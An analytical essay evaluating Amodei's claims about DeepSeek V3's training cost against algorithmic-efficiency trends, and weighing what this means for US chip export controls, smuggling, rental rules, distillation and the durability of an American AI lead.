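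Readers replied that Amodei had given 4x as the current rate, not the rate for all seven years. Byrnes changed his wording but doubted that progress had sped up so much, since the easy improvements should have come first. Another reader gave figures for the share of their chips' capacity that large training runs had used: 30% in 2019, 46% in 2022 and about 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. These figures support Byrnes's view that engineers work hard just to keep efficiency from falling. The same reader listed more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K2 that Gundlach's team hadn't tested, including one that might be worth 2x alone. A member of the team answered that their study stopped in early 2023.

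Amodei's 4x figure describes the falling cost of AI, so it should include gains from new hardware, which his essay lists among the things that shift the curve. Byrnes has a good case against 4x as a measure of algorithmic progress alone.

Byrnes also gives an example in dollars. OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and Karpathy's nanochat can now be trained for $73 to match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost fell 600x in seven years, or 2.5x a year from all sources combined. Byrnes guessed that cheaper hardware contributed 6x, better learning algorithms 5x, optimisation 2.5x and better data 8x. This decline is slower than the one Amodei describes. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and if efficiency gains grow with scale, the example understates how fast costs fell for models like Sonnet.

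### Why price is not cost

Amodei also cited a fall in prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about 10x less, which works out at 6.3x a year. He noted that DeepSeek-V3's saving was less steep.

The comparison is weak because DeepSeek saved money on training V3, whereas customers pay to run a model. A price also includes a margin. Suppose one company charges $10 for work that costs it $4, and a rival later does the same work for 80 cents and charges $1. The price has fallen 10x but the cost only 5x.

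Lovely's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies to Ever Reach Profitability* applies Amodei's argument to US companies' profit margins. R1 was about 27 times cheaper to use than o1. If DeepSeek's efficiency was only what the trend predicted, US companies presumably had similar costs and had been earning healthy margins. Researchers at those companies told Lovely that nothing about DeepSeek's results was unexpected, which supports Amodei, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. The inference about margins is plausible but not conclusive, because a normal training cost doesn't guarantee a normal running cost, and V3's compressed cache makes it unusually cheap to run. DeepSeek may also have accepted a thin margin to win users.

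Prices are a better guide to costs for models with downloadable weights, because any hosting company can offer them and competition should keep their prices close to cost. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running each model through a benchmark between April 2024 and November 2025 by multiplying the tokens it used by their price. Among the best-value models, the price of a given score fell 5x to 10x a year, although the strongest models became more expensive to run. For downloadable models, removing a fall in hardware prices of about 1.3x a year leaves roughly 3x a year for algorithmic progress, defined broadly to include data and distillation.

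Multiplying 3 by 1.3 gives 3.9, close to Amodei's 4x. The match is encouraging for him, but these are the costs of running models, not training them. Byrnes thinks running costs fall mainly because developers distil ever better large models into small ones. If he is right, the fall is weak evidence about the cost of training the large ones. The rates also vary widely around the average. On graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31x a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7x for the lowest.

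In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower fall. Zhu combined 21,024 list prices with 4,605 benchmark scores to build a hedonic index, which estimates how prices change when quality stays the same. Statisticians use the same kind of index for computers. From January 2025 to July 2026, the index fell by about 40% a year, or a factor of 1.7. Other reasonable treatments of the data give factors of 1.4 to 2.4.

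The two results can both be right. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the models that offered the best value, while Zhu tracked the whole market, where many sellers hardly change their prices. Half the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when new models such as R1 and GPT-5 mini entered it, and the index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. Because newer models often use more tokens, Zhu also looked at the price of a completed task and could not establish any decline. This is weak evidence either way, because the token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026.

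### V3 against other trend rates

The previous section kept Amodei's 4x and varied Sonnet's cost. With other rates, the same test gives a break-even cost:

break-even cost = $5.576 million × 2 × yearly rate

The factor of 2 is Amodei's adjustment for V3's lower quality, and the formula allows for one year of progress. V3 beat the trend if the comparable US model cost more than the formula's result.

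| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | Break-even cost | V3's position if the US model cost $20 million | V3's position if it cost $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.68x | image classifiers, 2012–2019 | $19 million | 2 months ahead | 18 months ahead |
| 2.8x | language-model pretraining, 2012–2023 | $32 million | 5 months behind | 3 months ahead |
| 4x | Amodei's guess | $45 million | 7 months behind | 1 month behind |
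| 10x | Ho's best guess, 2026 | $112 million | 9 months behind | 5 months behind |
| 16x | median catch-up rate, 2023–2025 | $178 million | 9 months behind | 6 months behind |

Amodei put Sonnet's cost at "a few $10M's", so the verdict depends on where the rate falls between 2.8x and 4x. Part of his 4x probably shouldn't count here, because V3 gained little from better hardware. Its H800s belong to the same generation as the H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek's cost figure assumes an ordinary rental price. Dividing the 4x by 1.3x to remove hardware gains leaves about 3.1x a year and a break-even cost of $34 million.

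Allowing a full year also makes V3 look worse. Using the gap of 7 to 10 months that Amodei gave elsewhere would shift every row 2 to 5 months in V3's favour. Dropping the quality penalty would add another 8 months at 2.8x, 6 months at 4x and 3 months at 16x. The size of that penalty depends on which version of Sonnet he meant. On the capability scale from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the October 2024 update leads the June original by the equivalent of 2.6x more computation, which is more than the whole penalty.

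If costs fall 16x a year, V3 is ahead of the trend only with all these concessions and a Sonnet training cost of $40 million, and then by less than two months. The catch-up estimates are the least certain, but they measure what DeepSeek was doing, and they suggest that Amodei's 4x was too low, which made V3 look better against the trend. With his penalty applied, V3 looks like a breakthrough only at 1.68x, a rate for image classifiers that he already considered out of date.

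## From the cost trend to chip export controls

For Amodei, the cost calculations were "just a preamble" to an argument about chips, which goes as follows:

1. Companies put whatever they save through efficiency into smarter models, so they keep spending more on training.
2. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026–2027.
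3. US companies will have those chips. China will get them only if the US fails to enforce its export controls.
4. If only the US and its allies have such AI, even a temporary lead might become durable, because AI can help to build better AI.

DeepSeek's place on the cost trend mainly affects Amodei's estimate that millions of chips will be needed, and the rest of his argument for export controls needs separate evidence. Amodei said the estimate already allowed for falling costs, so a model that was on trend gave him no reason to change it. A mildly surprising model wouldn't have changed it much either. If V3 was ten months ahead of a 4x-a-year trend, the requirement would fall by about 3x, for example from three million chips to one million.

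### Do companies spend what they save?

After Nvidia's shares crashed, Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella and others invoked the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently sometimes leads people to use more of it. In an early 2025 analysis, Epoch AI agreed that spending on AI chips would rise but thought the paradox was a poor reason to expect this. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use. More efficient use of water has often increased consumption, but better fuel economy in cars mostly saves drivers money.

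The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch from other things, such as human labour, to AI when AI gets cheaper. In the standard economic model,

spending on AI ÷ spending on everything else ∝ (relative price of AI)^(1 − elasticity)

If the price of AI falls 4x, AI's share relative to everything else doubles at an elasticity of 1.5 and halves at an elasticity of 0.5.

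The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. As computers got cheaper, spending on them rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then shrank relative to the economy after the dot-com crash. Epoch AI suggested that buyers already had what they needed, since a second phone adds little to the first. Spending on chatbots could follow the same pattern. Spending on AI that can replace workers has much more room to grow, because about 60% of US GDP goes to workers and about 0.6% to computing hardware.

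Epoch AI also distinguished two effects of better methods. They make the largest training runs more rewarding, so rich laboratories spend more (the performance effect), and they let more developers reach a given level of performance (the access effect). V3's main architectural ideas should still work at much larger scales, so they have both effects, whereas distillation mostly widens access.

Spending has since risen, as Amodei expected. CSIS reported that Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon responded to DeepSeek by announcing budgets for 2025 nearly 50% above the previous year's record. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that the same four companies planned to spend $650 billion that year. These figures show that investors were wrong to expect a fall in demand, but they don't prove that efficiency gains caused the boom, since the companies might have spent as much without them.

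Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year, compared with an average of more than $160 billion a year for each of the four US companies. Chan attributed China's lower spending to limited capital as well as export controls. Amodei called controls "the only thing" that could keep China from getting millions of chips, but he overlooked how few Chinese companies could pay for them.

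### Falling costs also help whoever is behind

On Amodei's illustrative scaling curve, a lab with $10 million to spend can match a $100 million lab's 60% model after about 20 months at 4x a year, but by then the richer lab has reached 80%. The poorer lab never catches up, yet it gets to every level eventually, and it gets there sooner if costs fall faster:

delay in years = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly rate of cost reduction)

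Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an estimate that the US would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. A lab with one-eleventh of its rivals' computing power, and no new chips, would be about 21 months behind at Amodei's estimated rate of efficiency gains, 4x a year. At the faster rates researchers have estimated for catch-up progress, the lag would be about 12 months (10x a year) or 10 months (16x a year). This assumes the lab learns about new methods as quickly as its rivals do.

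Whether cheaper training weakens export controls depends on what the controls are meant to prevent. They can delay a particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, but cheaper training shortens that delay. If the concern is instead that one country's AI will be stronger than another's, cheaper training leaves the gap in place. CSIS argued that it could even favour the US, whose companies can apply DeepSeek's published techniques to far more chips. Amodei was thinking mainly of relative military power, which is why he could call the controls "even more existentially important" after DeepSeek's success.

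### What the controls did to DeepSeek

| Nvidia chip | Description | US rules on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | the leading chip of its generation | barred since its release |
| H800 | H100 with slower links between chips | legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | weaker for training, better for running models | legal until April 2025, when the US required licences; the government agreed to grant them in July 2025 |
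| H200 | H100 with more and faster memory | barred at first; President Trump agreed to allow sales in December 2025 |

DeepSeek reportedly had H100s, H800s and H20s. Amodei wrote that any H100s must have been smuggled, that the H800s had probably arrived before the ban, and that the H20s were still legal but shouldn't have been. He took the mixture as evidence that the controls were working, because without them the company would probably have had only H100s.

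The history of the H800 makes this reading look generous. The 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips, so Nvidia could comply by reducing only one. According to CSIS, it turned the older A100 into a legal A800 by blowing fuses built into the chip to isolate manufacturing defects. The H800 needed slightly more redesign. US officials had expected such a product to take years and thought Chinese buyers would be limited to a chip from 2017. By December 2022 they knew they had been wrong, but they didn't change the rules until October 2023. Meanwhile, Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle H100s, because the legal chips were nearly as good. DeepSeek's H800s therefore show how much the first controls let through. The October 2023 ban is better evidence for Amodei's claim that the rules were adapting.

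Amodei also wrote that DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than US companies. If so, the controls had not yet held it back much. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in July 2024 that money had never been a difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He added that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results. CSIS reconciled the two views by treating the controls as slow to take effect. In its account, DeepSeek could still train V3 on chips from before the ban, but later generations of hardware would put it further behind. Amodei likewise predicted that the gap in chips would "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centres.

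Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argued that the restrictions had backfired by pushing Chinese companies to innovate. V3's design gives this some support, because it limits how much data travels between machines, where the H800 is weak. But CSIS pointed out that every AI company has strong financial reasons to save computation, and that DeepSeek's parent was obsessed with efficiency before the controls existed. Zhang's argument also doesn't account for what the same engineers could have done with more chips. The controls probably influenced which savings DeepSeek pursued more than how hard it pursued them.

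CSIS added that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so those it couldn't sell to China went to other customers, mostly in the US. A US advantage in chips could therefore grow even if the controls didn't slow DeepSeek's research.

### Smuggling, rentals and new rules

Amodei accepted that smugglers could get a few tens of thousands of chips into China. But he thought $10 billion of trade would be hard to hide, and a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Later evidence suggests he was too optimistic. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's data, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be between 750,000 and a million chips. Companies may have bought some of them before the rules changed, but the total is still close to the number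 he thought controls could keep out. By July 2026, Amodei was writing of "rampant smuggling" in a statement published by Anthropic.

Chinese companies could also use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time on chips abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The US government restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The rule treats remote access to powerful AI chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large blocks of them. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that exporters would also need licences to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees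 a high risk of diversion. Companies with pending or ongoing sales had 90 days to get the licences.

The US government loosened the rules on direct sales while it tightened those on rentals. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy H200s, reportedly including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that Nvidia had shipped "very few". But the government seems to have wanted more sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The department also held off on adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which would have required US suppliers to get a licence, and the government would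 probably have refused it.

Amodei's claim was about "well-enforced" controls, which the US hasn't had. Strict enforcement might still work, but the leaks show that it is harder to achieve than he suggested in January 2025. They also make his policy depend on a government that has repeatedly changed its position.

### Would a lead last, and would it matter?

Some of Amodei's critics accepted his account of DeepSeek. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translated a widely shared reply by a Chinese AI engineer, who called DeepSeek's success predictable and thought any team with enough money and engineering skill could have managed it. The engineer considered V3 superb engineering with existing tools, but drew the opposite conclusion from Amodei about export controls. They might delay some Chinese breakthroughs, the engineer argued, but AI resembles energy or cloud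 computing more than nuclear weapons, and China would find other hardware and other routes.

Amodei and the engineer agree more than the engineer's tone suggests. Amodei said only that a temporary lead might turn into a lasting one, not that controls would keep China out for good. A delay of a year or two could be decisive if AI soon speeds up its own development, but otherwise the engineer is probably right that it will matter little in the long run.

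Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that the short run is so important. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he noted that Amodei's essay had put transformative AI in 2026–2027, while Anthropic's May 2026 paper was about 2028. He joked that such AI was "always two years away from being two years away". But the change is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which still allows for 2027. In a 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "a year or two" more of scaling would probably be enough, and that AI already produced most of the code at major AI companies.

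Ding's stronger point is that organisations learn to use a technology slowly, a process called diffusion. In his research on more than ten general-purpose technologies, this took decades. Electricity changed armies gradually, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics. If AI takes ten years to affect national power, a lead of a year or two does less to offset the drawbacks of export controls. Those drawbacks include encouraging China to build its own advanced chip industry and supply chains that later controls can't reach. Ding also disputed Amodei's belief that China would pull ahead militarily if its AI were merely as good as America's, pointing out that Chinese businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the US rate.

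Anthropic believes that AI will spread much faster, and that a government could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". It cites Firefox, which used the company's Mythos Preview model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. That is impressively fast, but Firefox's developers were applying AI to software, which they can change at once, while an army also has to change its equipment, training and command. One reader objected that Ding had hardly considered AI that rapidly improves itself, and this seems to be the real disagreement. Ding's historical cases are a good guide only if AI remains a tool that people must learn to use.

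Anthropic argued that tighter controls, together with measures against distillation, might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Its main reason is that an advantage in chips compounds. Researchers need computation to test new methods, so whoever has more chips finds more compute multipliers, and the effect should strengthen as AI takes over more of the research. This is a good answer to the claim that China can make up for a shortage of chips through innovation. The argument fits DeepSeek's record less well, because a lab with fewer chips can also read about others' discoveries or learn from their models.

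In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, asked whether he was changing his doctrine. He still wanted measures that would widen America's lead over China "significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). In that article, from the Chinese state-run Global Times, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang saw a contradiction in seeking China's cooperation on safety while trying to hold it back. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese models.

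Anthropic stands to gain from weaker Chinese competitors, but that doesn't settle whether the policy is right. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raised the harder question of how a small advantage in models would become military dominance, given the importance of manufacturing, energy and alliances. In his 2025 essay, Amodei suggests only that the advantage might grow if AI is used to improve AI.

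### Chinese chips and models in 2026

Amodei predicted that China's own chips wouldn't compete with American ones "any time soon". The evidence so far supports him on total computing power. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese chipmakers have no access to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest circuits, and can't make high-bandwidth memory at scale. Executives at top Chinese laboratories say a shortage of computing power is one of the main obstacles to building better models.

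Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, is more hopeful. According to CSIS, he told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about making advanced chips in China. He said he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies towards over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Chinese chips could also help before they match Nvidia's, because running a finished model is easier to spread over weaker hardware than training one. Laboratories could use Chinese chips to serve users and keep more of their Nvidia chips for research.

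Amodei's prediction about models has been less accurate. He expected the crossover point, when several companies could produce good reasoning models, to end soon. Eighteen months later, in July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which anyone could download. It ranked above most models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). That April, a Stanford report had found that China had nearly closed the gap with the United States (Rogelberg, 2026, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*).

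The US still had the best models, and the blog Noahpinion stressed that it also had more computing power and far more revenue. Anthropic said in May 2026 that the US led by "at least several months". But in January 2025 Amodei had already put V3 seven to ten months behind US models. If the controls were having a greater effect with each generation of chips, the lead should have grown, and there's little sign that it did.

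Anthropic says Chinese companies stayed close to the frontier by evading the chip controls and distilling American models. According to The Decoder, it alleges that Chinese laboratories used thousands of fake accounts to collect outputs from US systems. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei wrote that distillation takes much less computation than training from scratch and can bring China "within a few months" of the frontier, but not past it. He had set distillation aside in the 2025 essay, but it was now central to his explanation of why China had stayed so close.

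The public evidence suggests that DeepSeek used distillation but doesn't show how much it contributed. CSIS considered the case against DeepSeek "quite strong" because its early models often introduced themselves as ChatGPT, but a model can also learn to do this from ChatGPT conversations posted on the web. An academic study mentioned by Geopolitechs found high levels of distillation in most leading models except Claude and Gemini.

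Falling costs could also explain much of the small gap. The lab with 11 times less computation would be only seven or eight months behind if costs fell 10x a year and its computing power grew 4.6x a year, the general growth rate that CSIS took from Epoch AI. This calculation can't rule out distillation, because estimates of catch-up progress already include models that may have benefited from it. But the trend that Amodei used to explain DeepSeek in 2025 also implies that a well-run lab with fewer chips will stay fairly close. To the extent that distillation narrows the gap further, chip controls alone can't produce the lead he wants, which is why he now asks for action against distillation as well.
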